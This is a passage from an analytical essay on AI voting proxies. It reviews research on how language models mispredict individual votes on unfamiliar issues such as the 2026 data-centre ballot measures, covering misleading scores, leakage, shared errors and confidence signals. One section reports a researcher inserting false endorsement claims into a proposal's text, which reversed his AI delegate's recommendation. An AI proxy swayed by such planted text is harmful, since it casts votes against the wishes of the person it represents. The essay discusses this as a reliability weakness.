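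Neither of these studies measures accuracy for one voter. If 60% of people like Ruth support a proposal, a model that predicts 60% has a distance of zero, but you still can't tell from its prediction whether Ruth supports the proposal.

### Topics the proxy never learned from

When a test leaves out a whole topic, the proxy can no longer rely on nearly identical questions. Chen and colleagues report that their fine-tuned model also generalises to subjects left out of its training, but all nine of their subjects concern daily life in a single community. Parking and lift installation are probably more closely related to each other than either is to immigration. They are probably also more closely related than school levies and data centres are for Ruth.

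*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found a much sharper drop. In its experiment, 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion on one of ten questions, including tariffs, health insurance and tipping. Each person then rated an AI-written summary of other people's opinions, for example on how well it represented the rater's own view and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers trained a language model on 80% of the responses to predict a person's ratings from the question, the person's written opinion and the summary. They tested it on the remaining 20%, which covered the same ten questions, and then on two new questions, about banning mobile phones in schools and about flexible working.

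They measured success by rank correlation, where 1 means that the predicted ratings put the cases in exactly the right order and 0 means that they are no help. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a much larger model, on the same data:

| Rating | Trained predictor, old questions | Trained predictor, new questions | GPT-4.1, old questions | GPT-4.1, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents my view | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
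| Informative | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.004 |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Fit for policymakers | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The good result on old questions would have given no warning of this drop. The people in that test were new to the predictor, but it had already learned how hundreds of others reacted to summaries on the same subject. Some of what it learned evidently applied only to those ten questions.

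Two new questions are a small sample, and rating a summary isn't the same as voting. The predictor also had one advantage over Ruth's proxy. It could read what each person had written about the new question, whereas Ruth's proxy would have nothing from her about data centres.

Jo sorted a larger set of survey questions into eight topics, including religion, gender, the environment and technology, then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. In all but one combination, the training brought the model's answers closer to the public's on the new topic. The gains were largest between obviously related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions, and from technology companies to online culture. Jo concludes that the benefit depends on how closely the topics are related.

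However, some of the gain may have nothing to do with topics. An untuned model's predictions tend to be either too concentrated on one option or too evenly spread across the options. Jo found that correcting this by the same amount on every question, without teaching the model about any subject, cut the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17, more than half the improvement from full fine-tuning. So a model trained only on religion might predict views on technology better simply because it has learned how spread out people's survey answers usually are. That would help a pollster but wouldn't help Ruth's proxy predict which side she is on.

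### Later years and new issues

Even a familiar question can become hard to predict in a later year, because people and parties change their positions. Retrodiction, or estimating answers for a past year, is easier than the prediction a proxy has to make. If a survey asked about school levies in 2010 and 2014, a model can use both years' answers to estimate those for 2012, but Ruth's proxy only has answers from before the vote.

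*Party Matters* (Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman, 2018) studied a similar problem by predicting votes in the US Congress, both within a session and across sessions. The text of a bill was not enough to predict votes in a new session, but adding information about the bill's sponsors, such as their party, improved the predictions. A bill's text may mean something different to legislators once the agenda and the majority have changed, while its sponsors still show which side it comes from. Legislators leave long voting records and follow their parties closely. Ordinary voters do neither, so predicting their views after a similar change of context should be at least as hard.

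The hardest test uses an issue that didn't exist when the researchers gathered their data. Jo's experiment comes close, because most of its survey questions date from 2016 to 2019, but those on COVID-19 date from 2020. Training on the older topics nearly always improved the model's match with public opinion on the pandemic. But the model came out in 2024, so its training text already included years of articles and arguments about masks, lockdowns and vaccines. A proper test would need a model whose training text ended before the pandemic began.

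None of these studies tests how well a proxy predicts individual votes on an issue that arose after its training, which is its most difficult task. The evidence from easier tests suggests that Ruth should expect her proxy to be less accurate on such an issue than it was on her old questions, but it doesn't show how much less.

### How a good score can mislead

Dividing a score by the retest ceiling can make a weak predictor look strong. In Deng and colleagues' shopping test, people gave the same answer in both waves 85% of the time. The model that used seven survey answers was right about 62% of the time, and Deng and colleagues accordingly report that it reached 73% to 74% of the ceiling. On the same scale, tossing a coin reaches

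0.50 / 0.85 ≈ 59%

because a coin matches half of all yes/no answers whatever the ceiling is. A more informative figure is how far the model has moved from coin-tossing towards the ceiling:

(accuracy − 0.50) / (ceiling − 0.50)

For the first wave this gives (0.6225 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50) = 0.35, so the model's accuracy was about a third of the way from 0.50 to the ceiling of 0.85. With the full survey history, it was about a fifth of the way. Anyone who quotes a score as a share of the ceiling should also give the plain accuracy and the accuracy of a simple guess.

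Always guessing the majority's answer is often the right baseline for a proxy, because it can be much more accurate than guessing at random. If an average of 70% of voters take the more popular side of a measure, a program that always picks that side will be right 70% of the time without any information about individual voters. A proxy that scores 72% on those measures has gained only two percentage points by using information about Ruth. The majority guess is also wrong whenever Ruth disagrees with most voters, which is when her own vote differs most from what the county would have chosen without her.

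Population studies need a simple baseline too. Huang and colleagues point out that many earlier studies trained a model on a small sample of real answers without checking whether the sample alone would have done as well. In their tests on five large surveys, using the small sample directly gave an average distance of 0.135 from the full survey. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama3-8B on the same sample did slightly worse, at 0.139, while their own method gave 0.113. For a proxy, the equivalent check is to poll a few dozen people in the county and see whether the proxy predicts Ruth's vote better than the poll's majority does.

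To test how much the proxy has learned about Ruth, a builder can also replace her past answers with a neighbour's and run the same questions again. If accuracy barely changes, the proxy is mostly predicting what people in general think. Chen and colleagues used jumbled life stories for a similar purpose.

A third problem is leakage, meaning that the answers may already be in the model's training text. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the public into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, and asked the model how each group had answered. When they asked for the whole spread of answers at once, the average distance between the predicted and actual spreads was 0.09 on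 a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead asked the model 20 times to answer as one member of the group, the results were worse in 77% of cases, often because it chose the same option every time.

The survey's results came out in March 2023, and the model's training text runs to October 2023. Gong and colleagues think the text probably didn't include the results for each group, but they can't rule it out because OpenAI has not disclosed what the text contains.

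Even if the training text didn't include those results, it would have contained decades of other polls and commentary on many of the same issues. The model did better than average on questions about abortion and about attitudes to race and gender, and worse for conservative groups. Abortion might be easy to predict because it divides Americans along familiar lines, or because pollsters have asked about it so often. This test can't show which explanation is right. The first would help the proxy on the data centre measure if that also divided people along familiar lines, but the second wouldn't, because few people have polled on data centres.

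Leakage can inflate a proxy's score on a test of individual voters even when their own answers have stayed private. Published polls show how popular a proposal is and which groups support it. These are the popularity and polarity of the ideal-point model, and the language model may have learned both from its training text if the issue is well known. The builder may then mistake recall of published results for an ability to predict how people will divide on a new question.

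To avoid this, a builder can write questions after the cutoff date of the model's training text, store the proxy's predictions, and only then ask the voters. The questions should cover subjects missing from the voters' past answers, and there should be many more than the ten Ruth's builder held back.

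## How does the guess go wrong on a new ballot question?

An accuracy score shows how often a proxy is wrong on new questions, but not why. Elections on data centres show which ways of guessing would have misled a proxy for someone like Ruth. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with about 73% of some 260,000 votes. Other trackers counted 41 or 45 measures but agree that the industry's side won only one. Because people rather than proxies cast these votes, the results can reveal a bad assumption but can't show how often real proxies make it.

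### An issue that cuts across party lines

Knowing where Ruth stands between left and right helps a proxy predict her view only if the new measure divides people along left-right lines, and data centres mostly didn't. In a CBS News exit poll that Lundry reports, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. A proxy that predicted Republicans would side with business would have been wrong about at least 62% of them, worse than a coin toss. In the ideal-point model's terms, restricting data centres had high popularity and fairly weak polarity.

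Party was still somewhat informative, since Democrats and Republicans differed by 25 points, but it would be a mistake to treat it as strong evidence. If a proxy knew only a voter's party and took these figures at face value, it could be 87% confident about a Democrat's view but only 62% confident about a Republican's. With the 85% threshold used earlier, it would vote on the Democrat's behalf without asking, but would ask the Republican.

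Independents don't always fall between Democrats and Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, in which 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed new local data centres. Opposition also differed by age, at 70% among adults under 30 and 57% among those aged 65 and over.

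In *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, the political scientist Barbara Trish (2026) describes an unusual coalition of local opponents behind these numbers that includes environmentalists, farmers, people struggling with electricity costs and people who want decisions made locally. Deeply Republican Edgewater in Florida and solidly Democratic Alhambra in California both voted for bans. Ruth's 40 answers might not reveal whether she belongs to any of these groups.

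### Falling back on an average

When a language model has little useful evidence about a person, its guess can drift towards what most people would say, or towards the model default, which is the answer it gives when it has no information about the person. In either case, the proxy may score well without predicting individual views.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a personality questionnaire. The researchers gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had each model answer 60 questions as each person would. The answers produce a score from 1 to 5 on each of five personality traits, and the researchers measured how far the predicted scores were from the real ones.

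When GPT-4 used people's posts to predict their openness, which covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, its average error was 0.50 points. A guess drawn at random from the scores of a large reference population had an error of 0.68. When Di Cursi and colleagues removed the posts, GPT-4's error rose only to 0.58, so more than half of its advantage over the random guess did not depend on what people had written. Two much smaller models, Gemma and Llama, had errors of 0.47 without the posts, which was lower than GPT-4's error with them.

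The average also hid large differences between people:

| People, by their real openness score | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |

Most people in this group scored high on openness, with a median of 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rates everyone as fairly open will do well on average but badly on the least open quarter. GPT-4 did worse than the random draws for that quarter.

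Beating a random draw is also an easy test, because a program can pass it by giving everyone the same score. If scores follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error about 29% smaller than drawing guesses at random from the same curve (the ratio is 1/√2).

The study concerns personality, not policy, and newer models may do better. The posts did help in some cases, such as cutting Llama's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68. But longer texts didn't reliably improve predictions, and people with unusual scores were generally the hardest to predict. Predictions of votes can also miss people with unusual views. In Lundry's count, the restricting side averaged 74% on the seven measures in Maine that, like Ruth's, would pause data-centre building. Guessing the majority's answer would have been right about that often, but wrong for every voter in the minority.

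A builder can find the model default on the new measure by running the proxy without Ruth's answers. A general test of the model's politics is a poor substitute because the political bias it finds depends on which test is used, as *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) argues.

### Opinions that have moved

Views on data centres changed quickly in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local ones rose from 49% in a survey ending in March to 61% in the summer. According to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), research for Heatmap Pro found that only 4% of voters would strongly support a data centre in their area, down from 13% a year earlier.

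Suppose a proxy had a correct record in March of who opposed a local data centre. If the surveys are accurate, that record would have been wrong about at least 12 people in every 100 by the summer. The number would be higher if some people had changed their minds in the opposite direction, because the survey totals show only the net change.

The proxy's guess about Ruth therefore depends on both when she last gave a relevant answer and when the model's training text ends. Even if Ruth hasn't changed her mind, a model whose text ends in March may base its starting guess on an evenly divided public.

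The parties' positions can move as well. A candidate for governor of Alabama dismissed fears about data centres in July but was campaigning for strict regulation by October, as Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) reports. President Trump warned that towns that refused data centres would be poor, but most Republicans opposed local data centres in both the Annenberg survey and the CBS exit poll, so a proxy that inferred their views from his might guess wrong. Republican voters may still come to agree with him. A proxy that learns from this year's results that party has little to do with views on data centres could be wrong in two years if the parties take opposite sides.

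Local events may also change more than one of a person's opinions. Mother Jones cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which, among people living within about a mile of a data centre, the share planning to vote Democratic rose from 54% to 61% between May and October. Nationally it rose from 53% to 55%. The poll doesn't prove that data centres caused the difference. But if construction near Ruth's home did change her politics, her old answers on other subjects would become less reliable too.

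### What the measure would actually do

People answering a general survey say what they think of data centres, but people voting on a ballot measure approve or reject a particular rule. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that several of the November measures applied only above a threshold, such as 25 megawatts of power, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. Ruth might dislike data centres and still think a ban is too blunt, or like them and want a pause while the county works out the rules.

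Lundry's results differ considerably between kinds of measure:

| What voters decided | Measures | Average vote for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they want data centres (advisory only) | 10 | 81% |
| Whether a specific project can go ahead | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A pause in building | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above some size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
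| A rule about procedure that never mentions data centres | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions on tax breaks for very large data centres and passed with 87%.

Lundry also argues that the words on the ballot mattered. The restricting side averaged 76% on the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% on the nine that didn't. But five of those nine were the procedural rules in the table, which averaged 51%. The other four must then have averaged about 80%:

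(9 × 64 − 5 × 51) / 4 ≈ 80

Measures without the words did at least as well as the others, except when they were about procedure. The gap is probably due more to what the measures would do than to the words, but there are too few measures to separate the two with confidence.

The wording of a survey question can greatly affect the answers, including the past answers a proxy learns from. Lundry reports an experiment that the polling firm TrueDot ran in a survey paid for by OpenAI. TrueDot asked a randomly chosen half of the respondents how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". The other half could first say that these positions had no influence at all, and only 33% reported any influence. A proxy that learned from the first version would predict that the issue mattered to far more people than one that learned from the second.

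A proxy could also predict Ruth's opinion correctly but vote against her wishes because it misread what "yes" would do. On 13 of the November measures, a yes vote meant allowing a data centre.

A person's view can also depend on how close a project would be to their home. When Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, 40% opposed data centres nationally, 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. So at least a quarter of those polled opposed data centres in their own town but not nationally. A proxy that had learned only the national answers would have misjudged many of them on a local measure.

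Concern about costs can lead people to support or oppose limits on data centres. In TrueDot's survey the most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, named by 23%, which would be a reason to support a pause. In Harwood, North Dakota, the one place where the industry's side won, cost was an argument against a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026), which draws on reporting by Fortune, says the regional chamber of commerce warned that the measure would cost taxpayers an extra $300,000 to $544,000. The measure's organiser also said that the ballot text differed significantly from his group's draft. About 75% of the 430 voters rejected the measure.

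In Harwood, opponents seem to have defeated the measure by publicising its costs, but builders shouldn't infer that support generally falls once a well-funded campaign begins. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by the group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 nationwide. The companies and their allies still lost almost everywhere. Support for the restrictions may have fallen from an even higher level, but a proxy that expected the spending to decide the result would have been badly wrong.

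### Reading the text differently from the voter

A proxy and a voter may respond to different parts of the same ballot text. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes a personal proxy he built with the language model Claude Opus 4.5. He first worked with the model to describe his views on how companies should be run, including a preference for transparency and a dislike of proposals that put ideology before evidence.

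Hall then tried the proxy on a shareholder proposal he expected to be hard. It asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. His principles conflicted, since he favours transparency but distrusted the proposal's political framing. The proxy recommended a no vote, for the same reasons Hall would have given.

Hall next added text to the proposal, including false claims that major investors supported it. The proxy then recommended a yes vote, although neither his views nor the substance of the proposal had changed. He concluded that a better system would give little weight to claims about who supports a proposal and focus on what the proposal would require the company to do.

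One person's test of one proposal can't show how often this happens. Hall also built a second system to imitate ISS, a firm that advises large investors on shareholder votes. With the right instructions, it agreed with the firm on more than 90% of 35 real proposals, though small changes to those instructions noticeably altered how often it agreed. It was harder to sway than the first system, but Hall still found an added passage that reversed one recommendation. This weakness matters even when nobody is attacking a proxy, because ballot measures often come with arguments from supporters and opponents. Ruth might skip a list of endorsements that sways her proxy.

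A much larger study suggests that language models can predict which messages will influence people but overestimate how much. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In such an experiment, different groups see different texts, and researchers compare the groups' answers to measure each text's effect. Ashokkumar's team had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers and compared the simulated effects with 469 real ones.

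The simulated and real effects were strongly correlated, even for experiments that were still unpublished when the model's training text ended. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. But the model systematically overestimated the effects, in some cases predicting up to double their real size, according to Diario de Mallorca's *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales*.

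Predictions can correlate strongly with real effects and still be far too large. If three messages shift support by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is double the real shift. Suppose a sentence about electricity bills would raise people's support for the pause from 50% to 54%, but would raise support among their proxies to 58%. Then at least four proxies in every 100 would vote yes for people who would have voted no. The *Nature* study measured average effects in survey experiments, not individual votes, so it makes this overreaction plausible in personal proxies but doesn't prove it.

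### A pull in one direction

Some errors push many people's predictions the same way. The clearest example comes from Germany. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) took 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash which party each person should vote for. They told Gemini only the person's positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and how important the person found each issue.

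They compared the advice with a simple formula of the kind that voting-advice websites use. For each party it adds up

w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + w₃|x₃ − z₃|

where x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to country experts, and w is the importance that the voter gives the issue. The formula recommends the party with the lowest total.

Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of people. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of people, compared with 19% to 20% for the formula, and about 15% had actually voted for the party. It recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. When Gemini and the formula disagreed, they usually still chose parties on the same side of politics. For example, Gemini recommended the AfD to some people for whom the formula chose the centre-right CDU/CSU.

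Recommending a party differs from predicting a vote. A person may agree with the AfD on three issues and still refuse to vote for it because of its reputation, so the gap between 29% and 15% doesn't measure prediction error. Comparing Gemini with the formula is fairer because both used the same three issues, although the formula doesn't establish how anyone should vote either. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini's training text may have included more about the AfD than about the smaller parties, or that Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts, but they can't tell which explanation is right.

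They also ran the whole exercise a second time. Gemini recommended the same party as before to 85% of people. The other recommendations changed randomly and cancelled out, so the totals for each party were practically identical and the skew remained. A builder who runs a proxy twice and gets the same result for the county therefore can't tell from this whether the result is skewed.

The Dutch data protection authority found a similar bias when it tested popular chatbots before the Netherlands' parliamentary election of October 2025. According to Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, the chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and passed over the middle ground. In a follow-up on the municipal elections of March 2026, chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Erikson attributes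 this to the chatbots having little information about the local parties. A county ballot measure has the same disadvantage. If Ruth's proxy has a great deal of information about the national argument over data centres and almost none about her county, it may give every user the national answer.

### Why shared errors matter most

Imagine a county with 100,000 voters, of whom 52% favour the pause. Each has a proxy, and the proxies are wrong about 20% of them. The share that the proxies report as voting yes is

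reported yes = true yes − u + v

where u is the share of all voters whose yes becomes a no, and v is the share whose no becomes a yes.

If the errors are independent and equally likely for everyone, u is 20% of 52%, or 10.4%, and v is 20% of 48%, or 9.6%, so the reported result is 51.2% yes. Chance would usually shift this by at most a few hundred votes, so yes almost certainly still wins, even though the proxies misrepresent 20,000 people.

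If all the errors turn a yes into a no, u is 20% and v is zero. The reported result is then 32%, and the pause loses heavily. Each proxy is right 80% of the time in both cases, so an accuracy score would not distinguish between them.

Errors that are much less one-sided can still change the winner. With 11,000 errors against the pause and 9,000 in favour, the vote is tied at 50%. So in this close race, the wrong side wins once more than 55% of the errors go against the pause. Proxies can also affect the outcome when only some voters use them. If 10,000 of the 100,000 voters used one, and 2,000 of their yes votes were turned into no votes, the vote would again be tied.

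Proxies built on one language model are likely to share some of their errors, because they share its training text and its model default. Agents on Habermolt wrote similar-sounding opinions from memory, which may be a sign of this. Hall has a related worry about shareholder votes. If three systems cast most of the votes, campaigners could study them and write proposals to suit them, instead of persuading millions of shareholders. One misleading passage could then change many votes at once.

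### Unequal accuracy and absent voters

Errors can also change a result when they have no overall direction, if the proxies predict some groups better than others. Suppose 60% of the county's voters live in town, where 40% favour the pause, and 40% live in the country, where 70% do. Overall support is again 52%. The proxies are right about 90% of the people in town but only 65% of those in the country, which makes them right 80% of the time overall. Within each group, yes and no voters are equally likely to be misread:

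| Group | Share of voters | True yes | Accuracy | Reported yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 60% | 40% | 90% | 42% |
| Country | 40% | 70% | 65% | 56% |
| County | 100% | 52% | 80% | 47.6% |

The pause now loses because random errors pull each group's result towards 50%, more strongly where the proxies are less accurate. The country's margin for the pause shrinks from 40 points to 12, while the town's margin against it shrinks only from 20 to 16.

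Such differences are realistic. In the Brazilian experiment, for example, the models were less accurate for people without a college education. But a proxy can also help a group more without predicting its members' views more accurately. In the German study, Gemini's advice improved respondents' agreement with their party 32% more for the least educated than for the most educated. Atkinson and Saproza measured that improvement against the party each person had actually chosen, and less educated voters tended to start with a poorer match. When they compared Gemini with the formula instead, its advice was no better or worse for less educated people, though it was slightly worse for older ones.

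People who rarely vote have the most to gain from a proxy. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated an electorate of 14 voters with broadly similar tastes and a minority of six with different ones. In each of 50 rounds, the group chose among five options. Some voting rules gave more influence to people who had often lost, so that the minority would sometimes win. These rules work poorly when people miss votes, because they depend on information about whom each result satisfied.

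Shah and colleagues therefore gave each absent voter a proxy. The simulation described every option by five numbers, such as scores for cost or feasibility, and each voter weighted the five differently. The proxy estimated those weights from the options the voter had previously approved. With proxies, influence was shared more equally than when absent voters went uncounted, and people lost fewer rounds in a row. Fairness stayed roughly stable until voters missed more than half of the rounds. When voters were almost always absent, their proxies had too few past votes to learn from.

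This is a good argument for proxies whose errors are small and unconnected, but the simulation leaves out nearly all the ways Ruth's proxy could go wrong. Its voters never change their minds, and the same five numbers fully describe every new option, so no question is out-of-distribution. Outside a simulation, the people who vote least often would give their proxies the fewest answers to learn from, and their proxies might be wrong most often.

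## Can the proxy notice that a question is unfamiliar?

A wrong guess about Ruth's view on data centres does her no harm if the proxy asks her instead of voting on that guess. To decide when to ask, the proxy needs a warning signal, a number that tends to be higher when its guess is wrong.

Researchers score such a signal by comparing wrong guesses with right ones. Suppose the proxy makes ten guesses and gets three wrong. Pairing each wrong guess with each of the seven right ones gives 21 pairs. If the signal shows more doubt about the wrong guess in 17 of those pairs, it scores 17/21, or about 0.81. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. This score is called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It doesn't depend on how common wrong guesses are, so *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses it to compare how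 well correct answers and refusals to answer can be predicted, even though one may be much more common than the other.

The score depends only on how the proxy ranks its guesses by confidence. A proxy that gives 99% confidence to every right guess and 95% to every wrong one scores a perfect 1, but if it asks only when its confidence is below 90%, it would never ask Ruth anything. A signal that scores well on familiar questions may also do worse on unfamiliar ones, just as the proxy's accuracy can drop.

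### Distance from past questions

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The proxy can compute a list for the new measure, compare it with the lists for Ruth's 40 questions, and raise a warning if even the closest one is far away. The usual score for closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and lower when they are less similar.

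This should catch the data-centre measure, since none of the 40 questions is about anything similar. But distance measures a change of subject, and Ruth's vote can be hard to predict even on a familiar subject. For example, two proposals to help tenants with their rent, one paid for by a tax on landlords and the other by closing parks, share most of their words but could appeal to opposite sides of the county. Her vote can also be easy to predict on a new subject. A measure to repair the flood sirens would be far from all 40 questions, but if nearly everyone supports it, the proxy can predict Ruth's vote without knowing anything about her.

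*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) measures how well a statement's similarity to something a voter has written predicts whether the voter approves of it. The data come from Polis and Remesh, two platforms where people vote on each other's statements. Approval was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the most similar fifth of statements than for the least similar fifth.

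They then tested whether embedding models respond to opinion or just to wording. For each of 875 real statements, GPT-4o wrote one version that reversed the opinion but kept the vocabulary, and another that kept the opinion but changed the vocabulary. An embedding model passed if it placed the version with the same opinion closer to the original. On pairs of ordinary statements, it passed if it placed the statement a person had rated more highly nearer to that person's own text. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

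| Embedding model | Ordinary statements | Wording against opinion |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65% | 48% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60% | 27% |
| BGE-large | 59% | 6% |
| all-mpnet-base | 58% | 8% |

Blair and colleagues explain this by splitting cosine similarity into a part for opinion and a part for everything else, such as topic and style. Suppose sharing an opinion adds 0.05 and opposing it subtracts 0.05, while near-identical wording adds 0.95 and a paraphrase adds 0.76. The reversed statement then scores 0.90 and the paraphrase 0.81. The flaw rarely shows on ordinary statements because people who agree also tend to use the same words. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) similarly finds that leading embedding models have a limited ability to detect negation.

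A proxy that uses a large language model doesn't have to rely on embeddings, but it may predict little better than a program that does. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) compared three language models with a program that uses embeddings to pick the answer most similar to one the person has already given. In a survey about light electric vehicles, the language models did no better than this program when they had about a fifth of each person's answers. They did beat it in a survey about automated cars, but that dataset is public and the models may have seen it in training. A builder can run the same program on Ruth's answers to check whether her proxy predicts them any better.

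These experiments test whether similarity predicts people's answers. Distance is useful as a warning signal only if a proxy makes more mistakes on distant questions, and the experiments don't test that.

### The model's own confidence

The easiest signal to get is the probability that the language model assigns to its guess. The builder can read it from the model's internal probabilities for each possible reply or prompt the model for a figure. Either way, the probability can be badly wrong on an unfamiliar question. If the options are yes and no, the builder rescales the two internal probabilities to add up to 100%, so the builder can't tell from them whether the question is unfamiliar to the model. The proxy that wrongly assumed b = 2 gave a probability of 88% when it should have given 50%, and the builder could not have detected the wrong assumption from the 88% alone.

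Researchers have known for years that neural networks tend to be overconfident. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automated marking, describes early work that used a network's top probability as a basic check for errors, with imperfect results. It also cites evidence that the confidence stated by models like GPT-4 is often better calibrated than their internal probabilities. However, *Reported Confidence in LLMs* finds that stated confidence tracks whether a model will commit to an answer more closely than whether the answer is right. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) concludes from earlier work that raw confidence often needs explicit correction. These findings come mainly from tasks with a correct answer, so they are only indirect evidence about predicting votes.

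Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test with opinion surveys in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*. They had 88 paid survey-takers answer questions on topics such as immigration, crime and health. GPT-4o then predicted each person's answers to 43 further questions on a seven-point scale. When its internal probability for an answer was above 75%, the system filled in that answer. Otherwise, it asked the person. Participants also answered the filled-in questions themselves before seeing the predictions, so the researchers could check each one.

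The system filled in 51% of the answers. Its average error was 0.97 points on those and 1.22 points on all the questions, which implies about 1.48 points on the ones it passed to the person. So confidence helped separate better guesses from worse ones. But every topic in the test had also appeared in the surveys the model learned from, so the experiment didn't test unfamiliar topics. The averages also don't show how many confident guesses were on the wrong side of the scale, which is what would matter for a vote.

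Other results on survey prediction are worse. In 2026 several companies began to offer "decision models", which seem well suited to voting proxies because they return a probability for every possible answer instead of writing text. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 of them on 100 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. Each model received eleven facts about a person, such as age, education and job. All 14 models predicted people's answers less accurately than a forecast that ignored the individual and used the answer frequencies of 163 other employees for everyone.

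The main reason was that the models' average forecasts differed from how employees answered. The eleven facts also contained little useful information, since even a statistical model fitted to real employees' answers improved on the plain frequencies by only 1%. A well-calibrated model with so little evidence would have stayed close to the frequencies. Ruth's proxy would have her past answers as well, and her ballot isn't a workplace survey, but the result is a good reason not to take a model's probability at face value.

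Models can also overestimate how many people have an opinion. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study, tested model predictions on 22 candidate questions for a residents' survey. On one question, a model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about the subject, but the real figure was 56%. On most questions, the predicted answers also clustered on one or two options, while real answers were more spread out.

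How the builder obtains the probability matters too. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of generating answers by simulating 32 million responses to political surveys in the United States and Germany. It advises against reading off a model's internal probabilities, as Chan's system did, because the resulting answers matched people's real ones poorly. The models tested were open ones that had not been adapted to the task, and a different model might do better.

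### Disagreement between predictors

A builder can also run several predictors and see whether they agree. One might use only Ruth's party, another her age, job and address, and a third her 40 answers. If they put her chance of supporting the pause at 80%, 45% and 30%, the individual figures are more useful than the 52% average because they show that the evidence conflicts. Comparing predictors can also reveal the problem with her housing answers, which fit both a dislike of building restrictions and a wish for cheaper rent. A predictor based on those answers may disagree with one based on a nearby power line.

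Agreement is strong evidence only if the predictors make separate mistakes. Suppose that three predictors are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, all three agree with probability

0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52

and when they agree they are right 0.512/0.52 = 98% of the time. If they are really three copies of one predictor, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. If they behave like copies on half the questions and independently on the rest, agreement means that they are right about 86% of the time. So a proxy that took agreement as proof of 98% accuracy could be wrong up to ten times as often as it expected.

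Predictors that share a base model are likely to behave like copies of one another, even if one is given Ruth's party and another her answers. If the model's training text links support for a pause to the wrong side, all of them may get the two sides backwards. Models from different companies are a better check, but much of their training text may overlap. The 14 decision models came from eleven providers, and all of them did worse than the plain frequencies, which shows a common weakness but doesn't prove that they made the same errors.

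Using different methods doesn't help much either if they all rely on the same evidence about the person. Ahnert and colleagues looked for the people whose votes in the 2016 US presidential election were hardest to predict. One was a strong Democrat in California who voted for Trump. A standard statistical model trained on other voters' answers gave that vote almost no chance. A language model given the same description would probably also have predicted Clinton, and their agreement would have made the wrong prediction seem reliable.

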